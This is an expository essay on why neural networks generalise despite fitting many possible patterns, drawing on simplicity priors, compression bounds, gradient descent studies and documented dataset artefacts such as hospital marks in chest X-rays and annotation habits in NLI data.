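The list of rules also needs a justification, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that no model has an absolute one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald expect the search for reasons to lead quickly to beliefs that did not come from machine learning, and from there to Hume's problem of induction. They add that deep networks make method and model harder to separate. A large network can represent almost any rule, so the list hardly narrows the choice, and the preference for one rule over another has to come from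 the training procedure.

### Real problems are not an average of all problems

Another reply is that the uniform average may not describe the problems people actually set. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of simplicity called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of digits x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Few strings have short programs. For a string of n random binary digits, the probability that the complexity is n − k or less is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance that the shortest program is at least 100 bits shorter than the string is below one in 10²⁹.

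Labels drawn uniformly at random would be almost impossible to compress. Goldblum and colleagues tested real labels by using trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts most labels correctly, storing the network and the corrections to its errors is enough to recover every label. Even counting the network's size, they compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and of most of the tabular datasets they tried to well below the length that random labels would need. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the assumption that such labels are drawn uniformly.

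Researchers have arranged tables of data about airline delays and advertising clicks as small pictures and given them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, which suggests that very different problems share some structure.

A held-out test gives similar evidence. If the labels of unseen photographs were decided by coin tosses, the chance that a classifier got 60 percent of 10,000 of them right would be below 10⁻⁸⁶. Someone who still held the uniform assumption after such a score would have to attribute it to luck and expect 50 percent on the next batch.

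Wolpert objects that earlier work of this kind merely assumes a distribution that favours short programs, an assumption consistent with his theorem. This objection is weaker against Goldblum and colleagues, who measured how well real labels compress. But they have not answered Hume, because inferring that the next dataset will resemble the ones they studied is itself an induction.

The finding also does not help identify the true signal. When every cow picture has a date stamp and no camel picture does, the labels compress to almost nothing, because a short program can compute them from the stamp alone.

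### Three ways to make simplicity a principle

If real problems tend to have simple answers, simplicity might be the principled reason to prefer one fitting pattern. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, gives each rule h a probability before any data arrive. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues use, it is

P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra bit of program halves a rule's probability, so a rule that is ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as probable.

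This prior leads to a guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (K(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If a rule can be written as a 1,000-bit program and is fitted to 50,000 examples, then with 95 percent confidence its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. This limit is informative even if the rule comes from a network with millions of weights, for which the bound that counts every possible setting of the weights rules out no error rate.

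The same inequality holds for any prior fixed before the data arrive, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of K(h) · ln 2, so it does not prove that simple rules are more trustworthy. A prior that favours some collection of long, complicated programs gives an equally valid guarantee for those programs. The guarantee comes from fixing the prior in advance, and favouring simplicity helps only if simple rules are in fact more likely to fit.

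No program can calculate K for every string, so practical methods use a code whose lengths people can work out. The minimum description length principle chooses the rule that minimises

L(h) + L(D | h),

where L(h) is the number of bits needed to write down the rule and L(D | h) the number needed to write down the labels once the rule is known. A rule that makes no mistakes has a second part close to zero, but it may have a long first part.

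MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, compares whole models instead of single rules. A model H has adjustable weights w and a prior over their values. Its evidence is the probability it gave to the data before seeing them, averaged over all its settings:

P(D | H) = ∫ P(D | w, H) · P(w | H) dw.

A model's evidence is the probability it assigns to the data, averaged over the weights its prior allows. When one narrow range of weights fits best, the evidence is roughly the model's best fit multiplied by what MacKay calls the Occam factor. For a single weight, this factor is the width of the range that the data leave open divided by the width of the range that the prior allowed. If a weight could have been anywhere in a range of 100 units and the data narrow it to 1 unit, the factor is 1/100. A flexible model's best fit is multiplied by such a factor for every weight.

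If a model's yes/no rules are all equally probable, its evidence is the share of those rules that fit the training labels. In the eight-case example, the model containing all 256 rules has evidence 8/256, or 3.1 percent, and the model containing the 27 "and" rules has evidence 2/27, or 7.4 percent. Both models contain rules that fit all five labels, but the labels favour the smaller model by a factor of 2.4.

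Minimum description length and Bayesian inference are closely related, and MacKay describes them as identical. If a code gives shorter descriptions to more probable rules, the rule with the smallest total description length also has the highest product of prior probability and fit to the data.

### Simplicity depends on the language

All these measures depend on the language used to describe the rules, so Goodman's riddle applies to them too. In a language where "grue" is a basic word and "green" must be defined in terms of it, "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter hypothesis than "all emeralds are green". More generally, a programmer can make any chosen rule the shortest by building it into the language as a single instruction.

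The standard defence of Solomonoff's prior is that a program can translate one language into another, so the values of K in two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator, and enough data will outweigh that difference. This works for rules that make different predictions about the data, but not for rules that fit it equally well. By Bayes' rule, the final odds between two rules equal their starting odds multiplied by the ratio of how well they fit. If body shape and the date stamp both fit every photograph, that ratio is 1 however many photographs the team adds, so the odds stay at their starting value, which depends on the choice of language.

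The rule with the shortest description depends on the language used to write it. A team that keeps the body-shape rule has to list as exceptions the forty brown cows that the labeller marked as camels, and identifying them among 1,000 photographs takes about 238 bits. The team could instead add the clause "or a brown cow lying down" to the rule. In a language with words for these things, the clause might take 50 bits, and the shorter description would include the labeller's mistake. In a language that describes only pixels, it might take 5,000 bits, and the shorter description would be the body-shape rule with its list of exceptions.

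MacKay's evidence has the same weakness in another form, because someone has to decide which rules belong together in a model. Wolpert objects that one can use this reasoning to favor any algorithm by redefining the models. For example, a model containing only the rule "body shape until 2030, then the date stamp" fits every label, so its evidence is 1, the highest possible value.

In MacKay's framework, we can still reject this odd model, because a model's final probability depends on its prior probability as well as the evidence. He calls the prior "subjective", and a sensible person would set it very low for this model. But we would then be rejecting the model only because of its prior, since the evidence does not count against it.

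### An artefact can be simpler than the true signal

Suppose everyone agrees on a description language. A date stamp is easier to describe than body shape, because it is a few bright pixels in one corner, while a description of body shape has to cover animals of every size, in every posture and from every angle. If the stamp takes 500 bits and body shape takes 20,000, Solomonoff's prior favours the stamp by a factor of 2¹⁹⁵⁰⁰. The Bayesian evidence would probably favour it too, because a stamp detector needs few weights and works with a wide range of values for them. A model of body shape needs many weights set fairly exactly, so it incurs a larger Occam penalty.

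MacKay found that evidence tracked test error closely across networks of varying complexity when the model suited the problem, but much less closely when the penalty on the weights was ill-suited. Even a perfect match with test error would not help here, because a model that relies on the stamp also does well on test photographs from the same source.

The labelling artefact is more complex than the true signal, so a preference for simplicity offers some protection against it. That protection weakens as the dataset grows. With 100,000 photographs and the same rate of mislabelling, listing the exceptions takes about 24,200 bits. Even the 5,000-bit clause is shorter than that list, so the wrong rule gives the shorter total description in both languages.

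A defender of simplicity can answer that the team should look for the simplest account of everything it knows. In a short account of farms, cameras and animals, the stamp comes from one camera, so a rule based on the stamp would fail elsewhere. This is a good answer, but it depends on knowledge about cameras that the photographs don't provide.

### Model size and the amount of data

A common piece of advice for keeping a model simple is to give it no more adjustable numbers than there are training examples. Baldi argues in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization* that this has no basis outside simple models such as a single weighted sum. Suppose a model is a chain of 1,000 weights, each multiplying the output of the one before. The model then multiplies its input by the product of the weights. One training example with input 2 and correct output 6 shows that this product must be 3. Countless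 settings of the weights have that product, but they all give the same output for every input, so it does not matter which one training finds.

Baldi also objects to the advice in principle. A phenomenon's complexity has no general connection with the number of examples collected. If anything, scarce data may mean that measurements are expensive, which may be a sign of something complicated. Baldi compares choosing a simple model because data are scarce to searching for lost keys only under the one lamp in a dark car park.

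This is right about what to believe, but the older advice can also serve another purpose, because a short list of candidates makes it easier to guarantee that the training error is close to the true error, whether or not the truth is simple. Goldblum and colleagues agree that the size of the dataset need not decide the size of the model. In their experiments, a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on the higher-order ones did at least as well as a small polynomial when data was scarce, and at least as well as a large one when data was plentiful.

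Baldi holds that there is no intrinsic reason to choose a prior that favours simple models, but that Occam's razor emerges from Bayesian reasoning anyway. If we have no preference between a class of simple models and a class of complex ones, or among the models within each class, then each class gets half the probability. Because the simple class is much smaller, each simple model gets a larger share than each complex one.

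In the eight-case example, if the 27 "and" rules share half the probability equally and the other 229 rules share the other half, each "and" rule starts out about 8.5 times as probable as each of the others. Given the five labels, an animal on sand with no hump and no stamp then has an 83 percent probability of being a cow, compared with 50 percent when all eight fitting rules counted equally. But for an animal with a hump and a stamp, the probability is still exactly 50 percent.

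Even the 83 percent depends on giving the two classes equal probability at the start. If all 256 rules start out equally probable instead, which sounds just as impartial, both answers are again equally probable for every unseen case.

### Can one assumption have better support than another?

Solomonoff's prior, a short code and a division into models are all assumptions that a learner brings to the data. Without assumptions, a learner has no reason to prefer any of the patterns that fit. Wolpert's *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* concludes that anyone who uses a method because it fits the training set is relying on an assumption about the physical universe. Wolpert's claims are about what pure reasoning can establish, and they don't imply that all such assumptions are equally good.

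Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, who deny that all inductions depend on a single principle such as the uniformity of nature. Sober argues that Hume wrongly moved from the claim that every induction needs some assumption to the claim that all inductions need the same one, which is like concluding that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother. The cow and camel team needs an assumption about cameras, which it can check by changing the camera's settings and photographing the same cow again.

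The check also makes assumptions, such as that the camera will work tomorrow as it did today, and those need support in turn. Sober admits this regress. Okasha finds it less troubling than Hume's circle, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the matter is unsettled. So nobody has shown that the team's belief about cameras has an ultimate justification.

The team can still compare two beliefs by experiment. If someone changes the camera's settings without moving the cow and the stamp disappears, the belief that the camera makes the stamp has better support than the belief that cows do. A sceptic can refuse to count this as evidence, but would then also have to reject every experiment in which a classifier failed on cows at the beach.

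## If so many patterns fit, why do networks generalise at all?

Trained networks do far better than guessing on new examples, which they would not do if training picked arbitrarily among the patterns that fit. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on correct labels classified 85.75 percent of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures correctly. Fewer than one in 10⁶⁸⁰⁰ of the possible ways to sort those pictures into ten categories are at least that accurate. A network with enough capacity can fit the training labels perfectly and still sort the test pictures in almost any of these ways.

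Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, compared neural networks with a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit its training data. Each function took seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, and returned a yes or no. The learner saw the answers for 64 combinations, which left 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, functions that fit. The random learner was right about half the time on the other 64 combinations. When the target function was simple, neural networks trained on the same 64 answers did much better, so they were not choosing arbitrarily.

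### A soft preference for simple patterns

On the leading account, a network can represent almost any pattern but tends to learn a simple one among those that fit the training data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias. A soft bias makes the network less likely to learn some patterns but leaves them all available, whereas a hard bias rules some out entirely, as when a classifier can measure only greenness.

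Wilson's main illustration is a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. Training minimises

error on the data + Σ γʲ · wⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ, so higher powers cost more. Suppose γ is 10, the powers go up to x³, and the data are the three points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x passes through all three, and so does the curve y = x³, but the penalty is 10 for the line and 1,000 for the curve. The cheapest exact fit is about 0.99x + 0.01x³, which is almost straight. If we add a fourth point at (2, 8), y = x³ becomes the only exact fit, and a model that has to fit the data will use it despite the penalty.

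Wilson's polynomial, with powers up to x¹⁵⁰, gives a reasonable curve for structured data and can also fit pure noise exactly. Zhang and colleagues had found both behaviours in deep networks and concluded that the field needed to rethink generalisation. Wilson argues that this was never necessary, because much older and simpler models behave the same way.

The polynomial shows that a model flexible enough to memorise noise need not memorise data that have structure. But Wilson wrote the polynomial's preference for simpler functions into the formula by hand. Standard networks have no comparable penalty on complicated functions written into them, so we need separate evidence that they have this preference and an explanation of where it comes from.

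### What a short description guarantees

The universal prior gave a guarantee that depends on the length of the shortest program for a rule, which nobody can compute. Wilson replaces that length with C, the number of bits in a file that stores the trained model. With probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where the description ends. Developers can use any training method, as long as they fix the file format before they see the data. After training, they compress the model and measure the compressed version's training error and file size.

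Suppose the file has 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, and the model was trained on a million examples. With 95 percent confidence, the model's true error exceeds its training error by at most 5.9 percentage points. With the same number of examples, the margin passes 100 points, and so guarantees nothing, once the file reaches about 2.9 million bits, or 360 kilobytes. For a model that needs 100 million bits, the margin is 589 points.

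Listing a network's weights takes far more space than this. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception needs about 53 million bits, and with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures the bound gives no information above about 144,000 bits. The network would have to shrink more than 360-fold before the bound could guarantee anything. Such compression seems possible. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights to 16.6 percent, with at least 95 percent confidence, compared with 90 percent for guessing among the ten categories.

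Unlike a measure of capacity, the bound also distinguishes the network trained on true labels from the one trained on random labels. Random labels for 50,000 pictures, chosen from ten categories, contain about 166,000 bits of information. A network that reproduces all of them almost certainly needs a file at least that large, and at that size the margin is already 107 percentage points.

PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") reduce the complexity term further. Many settings close to a trained network's final weights usually give nearly the same answers, so the weights don't need to be recorded exactly. These bounds therefore cover a distribution Q of settings instead of a single one. They replace ln(1/P(h)), the complexity term for one rule h under a prior P, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior. For a weight that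 the data narrow from a range of 100 units to 1, as in the earlier Occam factor example, the term is ln 100, or about 6.6 bits instead of 32. The guarantee then applies to the average error over Q.

All these bounds apply to a network that someone has already trained and compressed. They do not explain why training so often produces a network that compresses well.

### Random networks favour simple functions

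One explanation is that simple functions take up much more of the space of possible weights. To measure this, researchers set a network's weights at random, without any training, and record which function the network computes. Mingard and colleagues report that a 2018 paper by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this for functions of seven yes/no inputs and found that the probability of a function f falls exponentially with its complexity:

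P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. K(f) is an estimate of complexity based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. It measures how far one can compress the string of 128 zeros and ones that lists the function's answers.

The strength of the preference for simple functions matters because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total probability. If each has probability 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 together get 2⁸ = 256 times the probability of those of complexity 20. So a slightly weaker preference can leave complex functions with most of the probability.

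Earlier work could not vary networks' preference for simplicity much, which left open whether some other property explained their success. Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, which have an S-shaped response, because larger random starting weights weaken the preference in networks built from them. In a ten-layer network, they varied σ, the standard deviation of the starting weights, from 1 to 8. At σ = 1, the random networks were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most random networks computed complex functions because there were so many of them.

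They then trained both kinds of network until they made no mistakes on 64 of the 128 combinations. On simple targets, the σ = 8 networks made significantly more errors on the other 64. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. Error also rose with σ in networks trained on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. When the researchers corrupted 25 or 50 percent of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

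This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the preference and generalisation changed with it. A possible objection is that larger starting weights also alter how training proceeds. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this by predicting the complexity of the functions that training would find, using only the random networks' preferences and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. Their predictions captured the main trends. The results also show that a preference for simplicity is only part of the explanation, because the target has to be fairly simple too.

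### Does gradient descent do the filtering?

Developers find a network's weights by lowering the training error in small steps, rather than by drawing weights at random. This method is called gradient descent, and developers usually use a version called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which looks at only a few examples at a time. Many researchers think this procedure steers networks towards patterns that generalise. Others defend the volume hypothesis, which holds that weights that generalise well take up most of the volume of all weights that fit the training data, so almost any way of finding a fit will do.

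A simple calculation underlies the volume hypothesis. Suppose a share p of all weight settings computes the right function. A setting with true error ε fits all n training examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If we draw at random from the settings that fit, the chance of getting one with an error above ε is therefore at most e^(−εn)/p. Even if p is as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a million examples bring this chance below 5 percent for any error above about 0.7 percent. The chance falls with more examples because each one rules out some of the bad settings, which may be enormously numerous, and none of the good ones.

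*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 conference paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, tested the idea with a method called guess and check, which draws random weights until a network happens to classify every training example correctly. This is feasible only for tiny training sets, since coin tosses label even 16 examples correctly only once in 65,536 tries on average. With few examples, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, as did networks found by another search that uses no gradients.

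Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test and traced much of this agreement to a poor choice of starting weights. They used 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7 to produce 2,000 small networks with each method. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new digits and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 percent while guess and check stayed about the same. The original weights were large, so the networks gave very confident answers as soon as they classified all 16 pictures correctly. The training error was then close to zero, and SGD almost stopped changing the weights.

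Guess and check still beat a coin toss by about 33 percentage points, compared with 46 for properly started SGD. So in this experiment the network's design alone filtered out many bad patterns, but SGD added a lot, making less than a quarter as many mistakes as guess and check. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess and check had found and that already fitted every training picture, it improved almost all of them.

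The effect of a network's size is also in dispute. Chiang and colleagues reported that guess and check improves as networks get wider (more units per layer). Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD but made little difference to guess and check. They also found that adding layers made guess and check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. They do not claim that more layers are harmful in general, since their training sets had at most a few dozen pictures.

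*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results in a simplified setting called matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, given that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. The learner represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. Guess and check draws random weights until some fit the measurements. For certain kinds of unit, including tanh, the paper proves that this method recovers the table less well as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the data. For linear units and suitably scaled random weights, it proves that recovery improves as more matrices are added, until it is perfect. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well throughout.

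The most recent result supports the volume hypothesis for a more realistic kind of network. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Suppose a network has width W and depth D, and a smaller one of width w and depth d would be enough to explain the data. The small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways, because many of the remaining weights can vary without changing the answers much. This puts a lower limit on p. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Madhow and Wang show that a randomly chosen fitting network errs on at most a share

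w · d · W · D / n

of new examples. A network with width 1,000 and depth 10 has over nine million weights, but if a network with width 10 and depth 3 can explain the data, the numerator is only 300,000.

This guarantee gets weaker as W grows, so it does not conflict with the finding that guess and check can fail in very wide models. It shows that, with enough data, gradient descent is not always necessary, though Peleg and Hein's result shows that gradient descent can still help a great deal. Nobody can directly compare the two methods on a full-sized training set, because random draws would almost never fit it. But whether the filtering comes from the network's design, its starting weights or gradient descent, it is an inductive bias that the training labels do not supply.

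### Shared patterns before exceptions

The order in which networks learn is further evidence that they treat coincidences differently. Arpit, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, defined memorisation as what networks do when trained on noise, and compared it with how the same kinds of network learn real data. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, sometimes replacing part of the training set with random noise. The networks first learned simple patterns that many examples share, and only afterwards memorised. Some regularisers hindered memorisation but still let the networks learn from the real data.

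Networks may generalise because gradient descent learns features that help with many examples faster than features that help with only a few. The training error is an average over examples, so with 1,000 photographs, each one's effect on a weight is divided by 1,000. If a feature helps with every photograph, these small effects add up. If it helps with only one, its weight at first moves about a thousand times more slowly. Once the network classifies most photographs confidently, they have little effect on the weights, and most of the remaining changes come from the exceptions.

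This would explain why a network that stops training early avoids most coincidental patterns. It is not enough to explain why a network generalises after training until it fits every exception, because by then it has also memorised the wrong labels.

### Fitting noise without much harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noise in its training labels exactly and still predicts well. Suppose a labeller swaps 100 of the 1,000 cow and camel labels at random. The labels are +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel", and the model is a weighted sum of features. One feature, body shape, is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Each photograph also has a private feature, such as a particular speck of dust, which is 1 in that photograph and 0 in all the others.

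This model has 1,001 weights and can fit all the labels in infinitely many ways. If all weights start at zero, gradient descent on a model of this kind ends at the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That fit gives body shape a weight of about 0.8. Each correctly labelled photograph gets a private weight of 0.2 in the direction of its label, and each wrongly labelled one gets 1.8. A correctly labelled cow scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and a cow labelled as a camel scores 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. The squared weights add up to about 361, compared with 1,000 if the model memorised every photograph through its private feature alone.

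A new photograph has none of the old specks of dust, so it scores +0.8 if it shows a cow and −0.8 if it shows a camel. The model has fitted 100 wrong labels and still classifies every new animal correctly.

In real networks, the private features overlap with features of new photographs, so memorised mistakes somewhat reduce accuracy on those photographs, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests with partly random labels. Wilson shows the same gradual decline in a Gaussian process, an older method that predicts from the similarity between examples, so the effect is not limited to deep networks.

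Madhow and Wang extend their guarantee to wrong labels by showing that a fairly small network can add a narrow spike to the right function at each wrong label. They use the spikes only in the proof and do not claim that trained networks contain them. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong and the network gets deeper as the data grow, the error is at most about W, the network's width, times that share, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound is useful for narrow networks with few wrong labels. For a network of width 1,000 with 1 percent of its labels wrong, the bound is 1,000 percent, far above the highest possible error of 100 percent, so the theorem does not explain why very wide networks tolerate noisy labels.

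A related effect is double descent, in which error on new examples falls as a model grows, then rises, then falls again. The rise comes around the size at which the model can only just fit the training labels. Wilson explains the second fall by the growing number of ways larger models can fit those labels exactly. All of these fits have the same training error, so the preference for simple ones determines which the model learns.

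### The same filter lets artefacts through

All the guarantees above apply only to new examples from the same source as the training data. The earlier guesses were that a rule based on the date stamp needs 500 bits and one based on body shape needs 20,000. With 100,000 training photographs, the compression bound gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for the date stamp and 26 for body shape. The date stamp therefore gets the stronger guarantee, which is correct for new pictures from the same source.

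Learning shared patterns before exceptions doesn't protect the network either, because every cow picture has the stamp, which makes it a shared pattern. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple answer to a problem that has long resisted solution probably relies on a shortcut, so we should distrust it even when it passes a held-out test.

The weighted sum with the 100 wrong labels shows how this happens. Suppose we add a feature for the stamp, +1 when present and −1 when absent, and this feature matches body shape on every training photograph. Minimising the sum of squared weights then splits the weight of 0.8 equally between the two features. New photographs from the same source still score +0.8 or −0.8, and the 100 wrong labels still do no harm. But a cow photographed by another camera, without a stamp, scores 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, on the border between cow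 and camel.

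## Which false patterns survive a held-out test?

Artefacts pass a held-out test because whatever produced them in the training data also produced them in the held-out data. The date stamp on the cow photographs is an invented example, but researchers have documented many real ones, and for some they measured how well a classifier can do using the artefact alone. Artefacts enter when people collect the data, write the examples, or assign the labels.

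### Hospital marks in X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*). Of their 158,323 images, 112,120 came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana.

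They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A model could ignore the picture and give every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Because the model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a model on held-out images and got an AUC of 0.861.

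A network can easily identify which hospital an X-ray comes from. Researchers trained one for this task, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 held-out NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. A strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent confidence, though each region of the network's last layer also draws on pixels around it.

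They then trained a pneumonia network on images from both hospitals.

| Test images | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Held-out, both hospitals together | 0.931 |
| Held-out, Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Held-out, NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score for both hospitals together is much higher than the score for either one, although the images are the same. Knowing which hospital a patient came from helps a great deal in ranking patients across the two hospitals, but not within one.

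To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five percent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only how those cases were divided between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, held-out | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
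| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the highest held-out score did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95 percent interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Still, the held-out score was significantly higher than the Indiana score in all four unbalanced sets, but not in the balanced one.

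The problem remains even when all the images come from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a mistake in 6,254 images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1 percent in the ward images and 32.8 percent in the emergency department images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images.

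DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar failure in Covid-19 detection in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Developers had often taken the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another. The resulting systems looked accurate until the team tested them on images from new hospitals.

Testing at a new hospital is a good way to expose reliance on scanner marks, but not on artefacts of medical practice that hospitals share. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the drain. It would then do well wherever doctors use drains and miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* cites a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists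 had put in the picture when they already suspected cancer.

### Tanks, horses and bird feeders

The best-known story about an artefact is unverified. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly on held-out photographs but failed in the field, because the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. The details vary between tellings, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, so it is a good illustration of the problem but not evidence of it.

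In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on a standard photograph collection in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a line of text naming their source. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in such a picture when they removed the text, and it labelled a picture of a car "horse" when they pasted the text onto it. The classifier was an older type, not a deep network, so the fault is not limited to deep learning.

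Single cases like these don't show how common such artefacts are. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search for them across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Neuhaus and colleagues split a network's score for each category into components that track differences among that category's training pictures. They then altered a plain grey image to raise each component in turn. A component for "hummingbird", for example, was suspect if the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird. One person judged ten components per category, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the findings.

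Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in 230 categories. For example, graffiti alone was enough to trigger "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves were enough to trigger "koala". The total depends on the criteria, since they counted only features that seemed able to trigger the category on their own. An earlier search with looser criteria and a different network had found 630 in 357 categories.

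Test accuracy misses many of these false patterns. In ImageNet, for example, a feeder is visible in 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15 percent. No other category's training pictures show a hummingbird feeder, so the rule "if there is a feeder, answer hummingbird" is correct on the training data and presumably on almost all of the test data. Classifiers also call some fountains fireboats because of the jet of water. That pattern is easier to detect because ImageNet has a fountain category, and the mistakes lower the score for that category.

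Neuhaus and colleagues built a test from 100 of the features, with 75 real photographs for each that show the feature without the object. They measured how well a classifier's confidence separates these photographs from true pictures of the category, again by AUC. A large network trained only on ImageNet was 84.8 percent accurate on the ordinary test but averaged an AUC of 0.803 on this one. A network that ignored the features should score 1. These results don't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday photographs, because the researchers kept only pictures that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong.

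### Habits of the people who write the examples

People often write the examples in language datasets, and their habits become artefacts. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

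Without reading the caption, nobody should be able to tell whether a worker's sentence is true, false or only possibly true of it. Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It was right about 67 percent of the time on SNLI and 53 percent on a later collection, MultiNLI. Guessing would score about 33 percent on either. Workers who needed a false sentence had often used a word like "nobody" or "never". Those who needed a true one had often replaced details in the caption with vaguer words, such as "outdoors" or "animal".

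The 67 percent accuracy shows how well the wording of one sentence predicts the answer, but it does not prove that a system given both sentences relies on that wording. Gururangan and colleagues provided some evidence that such systems do. The systems' accuracy fell considerably when they were tested only on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong.

### Mistakes in the labels

Wrong labels are common even in the test sets researchers use to compare systems. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues examined ten popular test sets and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet's validation set, they estimated at least 6 percent.

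Many of these mistakes probably create no artefact. If labellers slip at random, new examples do not repeat the slip, so it only lowers the best possible test score. An artefact requires a systematic mistake, such as labelling brown cows as camels whenever they are lying down. Northcutt and colleagues found possible evidence of systematic mistakes in ImageNet. After correcting the labels, they calculated that a smaller network would overtake a larger one if mislabelled items became only slightly more common. We would expect this if the larger network had learned more of the labellers' habits.

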